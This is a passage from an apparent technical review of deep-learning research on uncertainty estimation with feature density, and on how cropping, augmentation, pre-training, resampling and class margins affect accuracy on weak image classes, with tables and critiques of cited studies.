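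$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change to an image from moving its features too far. An encoder that compresses 150,000 numbers into 2,048 cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible images, so the condition can hold only approximately or for some images.

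DDU encourages sensitivity with skip connections and *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If a block outputs $x + g(x)$ and $g$ shrinks every difference to at most half its size, the block can't shrink a difference by more than half. But this argument requires a limit below 1, and Mukhoti and colleagues chose a coefficient of 3 for each convolution in the digit experiments, so the constraint doesn't guarantee sensitivity. They also changed the skip connections to use every position, instead of one in four, when reducing the resolution, and replaced ReLU with a version that multiplies negative values by 0.01.

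### The test on ambiguous digits

Standard datasets contain few ambiguous pictures, so Mukhoti and colleagues made their own. They mixed a generative model's internal codes for two different MNIST digits and decoded each mixture into a new picture. An ensemble of digit classifiers supplied several plausible labels for each picture. They combined 60,000 of these pictures with the 60,000 ordinary training digits and called the result Dirty-MNIST. They used Fashion-MNIST for unfamiliar images.

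Three networks were trained on Dirty-MNIST, a set of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits: LeNet, VGG-16, and a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it took almost any value for images of clothes, which were not in the training data. In the ResNet-18, the feature-space densities of digits and clothes did not overlap. They did overlap in LeNet and VGG-16, neither of which has skip connections. Density did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones in any of the three networks.

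This demonstration separates the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, but the dataset makes them easier to separate than usual. Half of the training pictures are ambiguous, so ambiguous pictures are familiar to these networks. Mukhoti and colleagues also used disagreement within the ensemble to filter out "junk" images, which probably removed many pictures that were both ambiguous and unfamiliar. In an ordinary dataset, ambiguous pictures may be rare enough to have low density too.

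A further experiment tested whether the distinction helps in choosing which images to label. The network started with 20 labelled digits. Labels were then repeatedly added for the five images it scored as most uncertain, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When density was used to measure uncertainty, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels. With softmax entropy, it peaked at about 50%, presumably because many of the selected images were ambiguous digits that taught the network little.

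### Results on photographs

The table below gives AUROCs for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The CIFAR networks are Wide-ResNet-28-10s, compared with ensembles of five. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, compared with an ensemble of three:

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
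| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.603 |

Density beat entropy every time and roughly matched the ensembles while using only one network. The ImageNet result exaggerates density's advantage, because ImageNet-O consists of pictures selected because a ResNet-50 labels them with high confidence, so softmax entropy was bound to do badly. The 2021 preprint also reported a lower AUROC for every method on this test, including 0.594 for density on the ResNet-50, although the networks' accuracies were identical, so the scores seem to depend on details of the evaluation.

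The preprint also compares networks with and without the constraints. These are the AUROCs for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 ones:

| Network | Entropy, no normalisation | Density, no normalisation | Density, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| VGG-16 | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.864 |

Most of the improvement came simply from using density, and VGG-16 gained more from it than the residual network did. These results are hard to reconcile with Mukhoti and colleagues' claim that regularising the features is crucial. But on ImageNet-O, density raised VGG-16's AUROC only from 0.507 to 0.543, so the architecture may matter more for large photographs.

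### Later evaluations of feature density

The most useful later test is by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, who compared 23 methods of estimating uncertainty. They distinguish "near" unfamiliar images, which show new classes that resemble the training classes or are otherwise hard to tell from them, from "far" ones, which are easier:

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | DDU |
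|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.912 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.777 | 0.681 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.779 | 0.798 |

The CIFAR-10 rows confirm the original result. On ImageNet, DDU is slightly better on far images and much worse on near ones. The features of an unfamiliar dog breed may fall inside a known breed's region, where density is high, while the classifier still divides its probability between several breeds.

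The encoder may also be partly responsible. Hofman and colleagues started from ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50 weights and trained for only 20 more epochs, so any constraint had little time to reshape the features. The covariance matrices are also hard to estimate, since each class has only about 1,200 training images for 2,048 directions. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class (500) than directions (640), and density worked well there.

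DDU and the plain network scored almost the same on ImageNet when the task was to detect errors rather than unfamiliar images, at 0.928 and 0.927 out of 1. We can learn little about density from this comparison, because DDU probably used its softmax entropy for this task.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a warning from 2022 that single-network methods of this kind are sensitive to architecture and training. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, objects that they neglect calibration, especially when new images differ from the training data. A low density shows that an image is unusual but does not give the probability that the prediction is wrong. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also found, in a simulation with known probabilities, that distance from the class centres did not consistently indicate where predictions were unreliable.

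Researchers also disagree about what a low density means. DDU treats it as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. When *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)* (2025) applied DDU to satellite pictures, the ones scored as most unfamiliar typically showed clouds, low texture or ambiguous ground such as bare rock. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) fits one Gaussian to all the features and treats distance from it as a sign of blur or occlusion, which it counts as aleatoric. Both readings are reasonable for a blurred photograph. The missing detail can't be recovered, but the photograph would no longer be unusual for a network trained on many blurred ones.

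### Feature length and confidence

A feature vector can also be unusual in its length. If we ignore the constants $b_k$, the difference between the logits of classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$z_a - z_b = \lVert h\rVert\; (w_a - w_b)\cdot u$$

where $u$ is the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as $h$. The length therefore multiplies the margin between the classes. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\lVert h\rVert g})$, where $g$ is the winning class's margin at length 1:

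| Length of feature vector | Clear direction, $g = 0.5$ | Near the boundary, $g = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.599 |

A very short vector can't give high confidence in any direction, but a long one can still give low confidence if it points close to a boundary. Ambiguity therefore depends mainly on direction. An unfamiliar image may have a short vector because few of the encoder's units respond to it, and the classifier's confidence will then be low. If the vector is long, as in the cat-side example, the confidence can be extreme.

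Most of the measured evidence is indirect. Mukhoti and colleagues tested an *energy* score, $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which depends on both the overall size of the logits and the differences between them. It was barely better than entropy at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images (0.946 against 0.944) and slightly worse at separating them from CIFAR-100 images (0.889 against 0.894). On ImageNet-O it raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.514 to 0.558. Logit size therefore seems to add little, which is consistent with Shin and Kim's finding that including feature length did not improve error detection in most networks.

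Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, which is equivalent to shortening every feature vector by the same factor. This can change which images have the highest entropy when there are a thousand classes, though not when there are two. In the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the AUROC for detecting images very unlike the training data from 0.779 to 0.803, but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.927 to 0.914. The scale of the features therefore affects how useful entropy is, even when it changes by the same factor for every image. A direct test of how feature length relates to confidence would compare the two across images of the same class.

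### Lower activations in a dropout model

Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, report lower activations in what they call an "uncertain" model. They compare two separately trained models, not the certain and uncertain predictions of one model. One is an ordinary network, and the other uses *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off units during both training and testing. Repeated passes over the same image therefore give different answers, and the variation between them serves as a measure of uncertainty.

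Both models trained on noisy labels. Goel and Chen corrupted 35% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also used Animal-10n, a set of animal photographs with natural labelling mistakes. They then recorded activations on test images. Two of the layers with large differences were:

| Dataset and layer | Model | Mean activation | Unresponsive neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first fully connected layer | Ordinary | 1.44 | 9% |
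| | Dropout | 0.16 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, second convolutional layer | Ordinary | 0.044 | 46% |
| | Dropout | 0.015 | 72% |

The dropout model had lower mean activations in nearly every layer and more unresponsive neurons in most layers. It was also more accurate on test images. Goel and Chen suggest that its sparser features made the false labels harder to memorise.

The two findings are not independent, because a neuron counts as unresponsive if its mean activation falls below a fixed threshold. A model with smaller activations throughout will have more such neurons, even if their activations vary just as much in proportion. Smaller activations also do not necessarily mean lower confidence, because larger weights in the next layer can compensate for them. To learn about uncertain predictions, one would have to sort the test images by the entropy of one model's predictions and compare the activations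 they produce in that model.

### Whether uncertain and wrong predictions share features

Softmax computes its probabilities from the feature vector, so confident and uncertain predictions must differ in their features. But a confident mistake can have the same features as a correct prediction, as when a picture of a cat has the same feature vector as a correctly classified picture of a dog. Any sign of the error would then have to be in an earlier layer, for example as a late prediction depth.

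Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested whether the two have separate signatures in language models. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and features that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. They then switched off features of each kind while the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

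| More active when the answer is | Features | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain only | 700 | Accuracy fell by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Wrong only | 255 | Almost none on average |
| Uncertain, and also when wrong | 102 | Accuracy rose by 1.1 points with 55 selected features off |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. The different effects support this, but the two sets of features overlap much more than chance would predict. Of the 357 features associated with wrong answers, 102 were also associated with uncertainty. The autoencoders had about a million features, so two unrelated sets of these sizes would share fewer than one on average. Even if only one feature in twenty were ever active, unrelated sets would share only about five.

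The "wrong only" group is also unstable. The original comparison used only the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy and the quarter with the highest. When Patel and colleagues divided all the questions at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's "wrong only" features stayed in that group, and most of the others became associated with both. Some features in the original group may also have been false positives, which would help explain why switching them off had no effect.

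The same design would work for an image classifier, but many of the confident predictions counted as mistakes on ImageNet are correct, because the pictures are mislabelled. An unfamiliar image that the classifier labels confidently would also have low entropy and so be counted as certain. Dividing the images by feature density as well as by entropy and correctness would show whether errors on unfamiliar images involve different features from errors on ambiguous ones.

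## How data augmentation and pre-training change strong and weak classes

*Data augmentation* means altering the training images at random, for example by cropping or recolouring them, so that the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice. *Pre-training* means training the encoder on another task or dataset before teaching it the target classes. Both usually raise average accuracy, but researchers disagree about their effect on weak classes. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) found that random cropping sharply lowers accuracy on some classes. Cui and colleagues found that augmentation and pre-training help hard classes most. Both findings can be true because the two groups tested different augmentations and one group averaged over hundreds of classes at a time.

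### Classes that lose accuracy

The standard augmentation for ImageNet, *random resized crop*, cuts a random rectangle out of a training picture and resizes it to a fixed size. The rectangle usually covers between 8% and 100% of the picture. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the lower limit set at various points from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%, and averaged 20 training runs at each setting.

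Average accuracy rose to about 77% as the limit fell, but accuracy dropped from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". With the best setting for each class, average accuracy would be 79.4%, although this estimate is optimistic because the settings are chosen using the test images.

Cropping did not reduce accuracy for most classes. In a statistical test, 4.5% of classes were more accurate without cropping at the 95% confidence level, and 2.6% at the 99% level. The 4.5% is weak evidence alone, since about 5% of classes would pass the test by chance if cropping made no difference. The result at the 99% level is more convincing, because 26 classes passed and chance would produce at most about ten. In newer architectures, far fewer classes passed at the 95% level, with 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

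Weight decay does not depend on what the pictures show, but it also affected classes unequally. At the 95% level, 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50 and 78.8% in ConvNeXt-Tiny were more accurate without it. The ConvNeXt-Tiny result is poor evidence of a trade-off between classes, because such a high share suggests that weight decay made the network worse overall.

### Why cropping suits some classes better than others

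A crop keeps the label of the original picture, whatever part of the picture it shows. If a crop from a graduation photograph contains only the cap, the network is still trained to label it "academic gown". A crop from a picture of a zebra will often show enough stripes to identify the animal.

An augmentation is *label-preserving* if the altered picture still shows the labelled class. Balestriero and colleagues write $f^*(x)$ for the true label of a picture $x$, $y$ for its label in the dataset and $T_\alpha(x)$ for an altered copy. They prove that the trained network must differ from $f^*$ if

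$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_\alpha \lVert y - f^*(T_\alpha(x))\rVert^2 > 0$$

and the network fits the altered training pictures perfectly. The proof is short, because a network that has learned wrong labels for some pictures must be wrong about those pictures. But this only guarantees errors on the crops. Errors on whole test pictures follow only if some of those pictures resemble the misleading crops.

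To see how much of a picture each class needs, the researchers cropped test images and classified them with six pre-trained networks. Average accuracy fell sharply once less than about 30% of the picture remained. Some classes were still recognisable from 8%, while others became harder to recognise at about 50%. Largely the same classes were sensitive to cropping in all six networks. However, all six had been trained on random crops, so the results reflect that training as well as the information in the crops.

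Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that the effect of cropping on a class's accuracy depends on how crops of one class overlap with pictures of another. For example, some crops of cars show only a wheel. The network learns to label these crops "car" and then mislabels pictures from the class "wheel". Crops of one class can therefore lower accuracy on another.

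### Which losses remain with corrected labels

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the cropping experiment with ten ResNet-50s per setting, and scored the predictions against both the original labels and the fuller ReaL labels. They measured the loss for a class $k$ as its best accuracy at any setting minus its accuracy at the standard 8% limit:

$$\Delta a_k = \max_s a_k(s) - a_k(8\%)$$

Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than four percentage points of accuracy. Under the ReaL labels, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11 points. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under ReaL it was highest with the strongest cropping. The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels fell by an average of five points under those labels and one point under ReaL.

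The researchers then examined which wrong labels became more common with strong cropping. They took the most affected classes under either set of labels, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. They sorted the confusions by how similar the two classes are in meaning and how often both labels are valid for the same picture:

| Kind of confusion | Similar in meaning | Both labels often valid | Example | Share |
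|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Yes | No | Frying pan, wok | 53% |
| Co-occurring | Usually less so | Yes | Academic gown, mortarboard | 21% |
| Ambiguous | Yes | Yes | Sunglass, sunglasses | 16% |
| Unrelated | No | No | Bath towel, pillow | 10% |

These are shares of confusions rather than classes, and one class can have several confusions. "Overskirt", for example, has four. The categories are partly a matter of judgement. "Chain" and "necklace" count as ambiguous although both labels apply to only 15% of the relevant pictures, while "overskirt" and "gown" count mainly as fine-grained although both labels apply to 50%. Still, more than half of the confusions are between similar but distinct classes, so label problems do not explain all the losses.

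One of the affected classes is "screen", the least accurate class in Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50. Strong cropping increased the share of screen pictures labelled "desktop computer" by 7.8 points and the share labelled "monitor" by 3.2. But the shares of desktop computer and monitor pictures labelled "screen" fell by up to 7.0 and 6.4 points respectively. Much of the change was therefore a shift between labels that often fit the same picture. The damage to "muzzle" is clearer. The share of muzzle pictures labelled "sandal" rose by 3.2 points, with no corresponding improvement for sandals.

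Uneven class sizes may also contribute. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 104 have fewer than the usual 1,300 training images, and 21% of these 104 were among the most affected classes. If the most affected classes are the 50 worst under each set of labels, they make up at most 10% of all classes, so classes with fewer images are at least twice as common among them as chance would predict.

### Changing the crops for a few classes

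Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harmed, but those classes still lost accuracy when the rest were cropped more strongly. They suggest that cropping most of the training set is enough to bias the network on every class.

Overlap between classes is a more specific explanation. Suppose that "car" and "wheel" have 1,000 training pictures each, and that cropping turns 300 car pictures and 600 wheel pictures into close-ups of a wheel. Two-thirds of the close-ups are then labelled "wheel", so the network should learn to predict "wheel" for them. Suppose also that only 100 of the wheel pictures are close-ups before cropping. If researchers stop cropping "wheel", only 100 of the 400 close-ups are labelled "wheel", and the network should predict "car". If they instead crop "car" more gently, so that only 50 car pictures become close-ups, 600 of the 650 close-ups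 are labelled "wheel".

Kirichenko and colleagues based their policy on this idea. They chose the classes that attracted the most additional wrong predictions under strong cropping, such as "car" in this example. For each one, they chose the crop limit that minimised the sum of two kinds of error, pictures of the class that the network missed and other pictures that it wrongly assigned to the class. The resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

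| Cropping policy | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8% limit | 53.9 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Mild 60% limit | 59.1 | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| No random crops for affected classes | 43.0 | 77.9 | 76.1 |
| Limit adjusted for 50 classes | 56.3 | 77.8 | 76.7 |

Adjusting the cropping for 50 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 points, just under half the gain from mild cropping, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Leaving the affected classes uncropped made them much worse, as we would expect from the car example. The 2.4-point gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers appear to have set the cropping limits using the same validation images on which they report accuracy.

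The policy also raised accuracy on the affected classes by 1.4 to 1.6 points when measured with ReaL labels. In a small vision transformer, adjusting the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected ones from 52.3% to 55.5%. But applying the policy late did not help. When the researchers trained a finished ResNet-50 for five more epochs, accuracy on the affected classes fell to 53.4% with either the standard or the adjusted crops. They suspect that the network had already memorised the training images.

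### Larger gains for hard classes

Cui and colleagues tested several other augmentations. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations, such as rotation and shearing, that an automatic search has selected. Cutout hides part of a picture. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

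CutMix replaces a region of one picture with a region of another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each picture covers. Mixup also changes the label along with the picture, unlike ordinary cropping.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a ViT-B on ImageNet and a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100:

| Added augmentation | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | CIFAR-100, easy | CIFAR-100, hard |
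|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | +0.9 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| Mixup | +0.5 | +2.2 | −0.9 | +1.4 |
| CutMix | +0.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
| Cutout | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| AutoAugment, Mixup and CutMix | +1.4 | +4.7 | not tested | not tested |

The CIFAR-100 figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between the groups. Cui and colleagues also used the network without added augmentation to sort the classes, so the sorting partly reflects chance in that training run. If class accuracies vary by about two points between runs, retraining the same network would lower accuracy on the easy third by about 0.4 points and raise it on the hard third by as much. That could explain much of the loss on easy classes, but not the gains of 2 to 4 points on hard ones.

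For pre-training, Cui and colleagues used *masked modelling*, which hides parts of each picture and trains the network to reconstruct them without labels. Compared with a ViT-B trained from scratch for 300 epochs, the pre-trained one was 4.1 points more accurate on the hard third and 1.1 points on the easy third. The pre-trained network has exactly the same accuracies as the one with all three augmentations and is almost certainly the same network, so this result is not independent of the augmentation result.

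The type of pre-training also matters. Starting a ResNet-50 from contrastive pre-training, the same general approach as SimCLR, raised the hard third by only 0.2 points and the easy third not at all. Longer training from scratch helped ViT-B more than pre-training did. Training for 300 epochs instead of apparently 100 raised the hard third by 5.2 points and the easy third by 2.1. Hard classes may therefore gain more points than easy ones from almost anything that improves the network.

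Pre-training had much larger effects on some smaller datasets. Cui and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch or from weights already trained on ImageNet, with these accuracies for the best and worst classes:

| Dataset | Images per class | Best and worst, from scratch | Best and worst, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | about 200 | 79.0, 16.0 | 98.0, 56.0 |
| StanfordCars | about 80 | 95.3, 31.0 | 100, 40.0 |
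| Flowers102 | 40 to 258 | 100, 4.7 | 100, 50.0 |
| FGVCAircraft | 100 | 91.2, 9.0 | 100, 39.3 |
| Food101 | 1,000 | 98.4, 55.2 | 99.2, 48.4 |

Accuracy on the worst class was higher with pre-training on every dataset except Food101, which has by far the most images per class. Pre-training may therefore help weak classes mainly when they have few training images. However, the worst class may not be the same with and without pre-training, and its accuracy is a noisy measure on datasets with few test images per class.

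### Points gained and errors removed

Whether the gap between easy and hard classes narrows depends on how one measures it. For ViT-B, masked pre-training reduced the error rate on the hard third from 35.2% to 31.1%, and on the easy third from 5.7% to 4.6%. The difference between the two error rates shrank from 29.5 to 26.5 points. But pre-training removed a larger share of the errors on easy classes:

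| Third | Accuracy before and after | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3, 95.4 | 1.1 | 19% | 1.25 |
| Medium | 84.3, 86.6 | 2.3 | 15% | 1.20 |
| Hard | 64.8, 68.9 | 4.1 | 12% | 1.20 |

An image from a hard class was 6.2 times as likely to get the wrong label as one from an easy class before pre-training, and 6.8 times as likely afterwards. The absolute gain in accuracy matters more for counting correct labels, while the ratio matters more for comparing the risk of error between classes.

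The last column gives the change in the odds, the number of correct predictions for each wrong one. The odds rose by about the same factor in all three groups. Multiplying every class's odds by the same factor would add more points of accuracy on hard classes, because they have more errors to correct. The ViT-B figures are therefore no evidence that pre-training corrects a problem specific to hard classes.

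Incorrect labels complicate the comparison, because better features can't correct an error that exists only in the label. But to explain the whole difference between the two shares in the table, such errors would have to make up about 40% of the original errors on the hard third and none on the easy third.

The three augmentations together show the same pattern on ImageNet, removing 13% of the errors on hard classes and 23% on easy ones. But CutMix on CIFAR-100 removed 13% of the errors on hard classes and none on easy ones, so it favoured hard classes by every measure, even after allowing for how Cui and colleagues sorted the classes.

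### How both results can hold

Cui and colleagues did not test the effect of random cropping. Their ImageNet networks were apparently all trained with it, so the tables show the effect of other methods on networks that cropping may already have harmed. They also sorted the classes with a ResNet-50 trained on random crops, which made a class harmed by cropping more likely to be in the hard third.

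An average gain can also include large losses for some classes. The hard third of ImageNet has about 333 classes. If 50 of them lost five points each and the other 283 gained 5.7 points each, the average would still rise by 4.1 points. Cui and colleagues also plot the change for each class, and describe larger gains for "most" hard classes, not all.

Other augmentations also appear to help some classes and hurt others. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RandAugment, which chooses image operations at random, raised a small vision transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about four points. On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy from 78.1% to 78.5%, but some classes lost accuracy, mostly because the model confused them more often with other classes in the same superclass. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation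 are Class Dependent* (2023) also argues that methods like Mixup affect classes differently. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) attributes much of the unevenness to how well an augmentation preserves the labels of each class.

### Whether the features improve

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy and confusion between classes. Cui and colleagues measured features when they looked for the cause of unequal accuracy, but they did not compare features before and after augmentation or pre-training. Their claim that these methods give hard classes better features is plausible, but they tested only the resulting accuracies.

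Balestriero and colleagues tested the features most directly. They trained encoders on ImageNet with different crop limits, froze them, and fitted a new final layer to the species dataset iNaturalist. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% as the crops became stronger. Because only the encoder's training differed, the drop must have come from the features. But this is one class picked from 10,000, and if the dataset was the iNat21 version, the drop amounts to four validation pictures.

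Recent work has examined how augmentation affects a network's internal workings or its transfer to other tasks, mostly for whole models rather than individual classes. Dorneles and Garcia (2025), in *An approach based on class activation maps*, measure how much each pixel matters to the prediction and find that different augmentations change this in different ways. *ForAug* (2025), which composes new training images in a controlled way, made two vision transformers better at later tasks without raising their ImageNet accuracy. An augmentation can therefore improve features without visibly changing accuracy on the original task, so accuracy tables may not show some improvements or declines in the features.

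*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off in crop size. Smaller crops make it easier to find similar-looking pieces in two pictures of the same class, but they can also make two pieces of the same picture look less alike. The theory measures this similarity using the pictures themselves, not learned features. The best crop size would presumably differ between a class with a uniform texture and one whose pictures contain many different objects.

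Crops that miss the object may do less harm when training uses no labels, because the network isn't trained to classify a picture of a cap as an academic gown. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) found that random cropping was the most useful part of a standard set of augmentations for two tasks that depend on recognising objects, even though small crops can leave the object out. Researchers could test whether label-free pre-training protects weak classes by pre-training encoders with strong and mild crops, with and without labels, and comparing the feature spread and accuracy of the classes that Kirichenko and colleagues identified.

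## Resampling and margins aimed at the weak classes

Classes whose features spread widely tend to be less accurate, but this correlation does not show that the spread causes the errors. An experiment could show this by making a hard class more compact, changing nothing else, and finding that its accuracy rises. Several groups have tried giving hard classes more training images or changing the loss, and these methods narrow the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes a little. However, none of the experiments changes spread alone, and in one, accuracy on hard classes rises even though the spread can't have changed.

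### Difficulty amplification

Part of a class's difficulty may depend on what else the network is learning. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested this with pairs of equally large groups of images. They trained networks on each group separately, then on both groups together. The estimated disparity $\tilde d$ is the difference in accuracy between the separately trained networks, and the observed disparity $d$ is the difference within the jointly trained one. Their ratio is the *amplification factor*:

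$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde d}$$

Suppose separate networks score 98% on an easy group and 80% on a hard one, and a joint network scores 97% and 75%. Then $k$ is 22/18, or about 1.2.

Bell and Sagun found that a ResNet-18 easily told flowers from aquatic mammals but had trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, all four being superclasses in CIFAR-100. They then merged the four into a task with two labels, each covering one superclass from the easy pair and one from the hard pair. The network learned every training image in both pairs, but on test images the gap between the pairs was wider than expected from training on each pair separately. They attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple patterns before complex ones.

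They repeated the experiment with 30 such tasks and estimated $k$ at 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet. If the ± figures are standard errors, the evidence for amplification in ResNet-18 is fairly weak, since 1.19 is about 1.6 standard errors above 1. Wider versions of the network had a $k$ close to 1. Stopping training early raised $k$, weight decay made almost no difference, and a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the pixels brought it below 1.

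Merging the superclasses also creates new confusions. Aquatic mammals have the opposite label to one of the two land-mammal superclasses, so the network has to separate animals such as otters from similar animals that were not in the same task before. This could lower accuracy on the hard pair even if simplicity bias had no effect.

A second experiment avoids the problem because every group has the same labels. It uses FairFace, a set of face photographs annotated with age and perceived race. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 to predict age from equal numbers of images per racial group, with matching ages. The network did worst on faces annotated as Black, and the gap to the other groups exceeded the estimate in all but one comparison. For faces annotated as White, the gaps were smaller than estimated. The gaps shrank when the researchers gave the network about 1.6 times as many images of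 the weakest group. Drawing that group's existing images twice as often helped less.

### Hardness-based resampling

*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, by Pukowski and Osmani, applies a similar remedy to classes. They estimate an image's hardness from its *area under the margin*. After each pass through the training set, they subtract the highest logit among the wrong classes from the logit of the true class, then average these differences over all of training. A low or negative average means a hard image. They average the estimates over ten networks, by which point the values have stabilised. In a separate thesis, Pukowski found that hardness rankings from a single training run are unreliable.

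They then convert the class averages into scores $H_c$, which are higher for harder classes, and share out the training images in proportion:

$$b_c = \frac{H_c}{\sum_k H_k}\, N, \qquad b'_c = a_c + \alpha\,(b_c - a_c)$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, $a_c$ is the original number of images in the class and $b'_c$ is the new number. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For example, three classes with 500 images each and scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 get 400, 500 and 600 images with $\alpha = 1$, and 300, 500 and 700 with $\alpha = 2$.

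Pukowski and Osmani removed the easiest images from easy classes and added images to hard ones. The added images were copies of existing images, blends of existing images (a method called SMOTE), or new images generated by EDM, a diffusion model. They took the generated images from a public collection of a million, choosing them at random, near the class's average hardness, or from among the hardest.

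The hardest pictures worked best, reducing the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 points on CIFAR-100. These reductions were nearly twice those from randomly chosen pictures. Average accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Elsewhere the paper reports smaller reductions, of about 0.5 points and 1 point, probably because those figures are for a lower $\alpha$.

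Adding real images may work even better. Pukowski and Osmani trained on only part of each dataset and used the remaining images as the additions, which narrowed the gap by about 4 points on CIFAR-100. On these reduced versions of CIFAR-100, copies also narrowed the gap significantly at every training-set size, and new real images had roughly twice the effect. These results don't support their description of the effect of copies and blends as negligible.

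Copies contain no new information about a class, so they probably work by changing how often the network predicts it. Suppose one class grows from 500 to 700 images and another shrinks from 500 to 300. For an image that could belong to either, training shifts the difference between the two logits by $\ln(700/300)$, about 0.85, in favour of the larger class. Adding constants to the final layer's biases $b_k$ would produce the same shift without changing any feature.

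The figures for *precision*, the share of images given a label that belong to that class, also suggest such a shift. The classifier correctly labelled more images from the hard classes, but it also gave those labels to more images from other classes, so the precision gap widened as the accuracy gap narrowed. The new images may also have improved the features, but recall and precision can't show whether they did. If an ordinary network with adjusted constants narrowed the accuracy gap just as much, better features would not be needed to explain the result.

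### Larger margins for some classes

Zhu and colleagues keep the training images and change the loss. Their method, MR², is the most direct attempt so far to act on feature spread. One part of it divides all the logits of a training image from class $y$ by a number $\gamma_y$ before the softmax, which gives the loss

$$\ell = \ln\Big[1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{(z_k - z_y)/\gamma_y}\Big]$$

The number $\gamma_y$ is the class's *margin*. With $K$ classes and an average margin of $\bar c$, it is

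$$\gamma_y = \bar c\,K\,\frac{(\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2 + s_y^2)^{1/3}}{\sum_k (\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + s_k^2)^{1/3}}$$

An average of about 2 worked best. The table works through the formula for two pairs of invented classes with that average:

| Class | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | $s^2$ | Sum | Cube root | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Very wide | 7 | 20 | 27 | 3 | 2.4 |
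| Compact | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.0625 | 1.020 | 1.96 |
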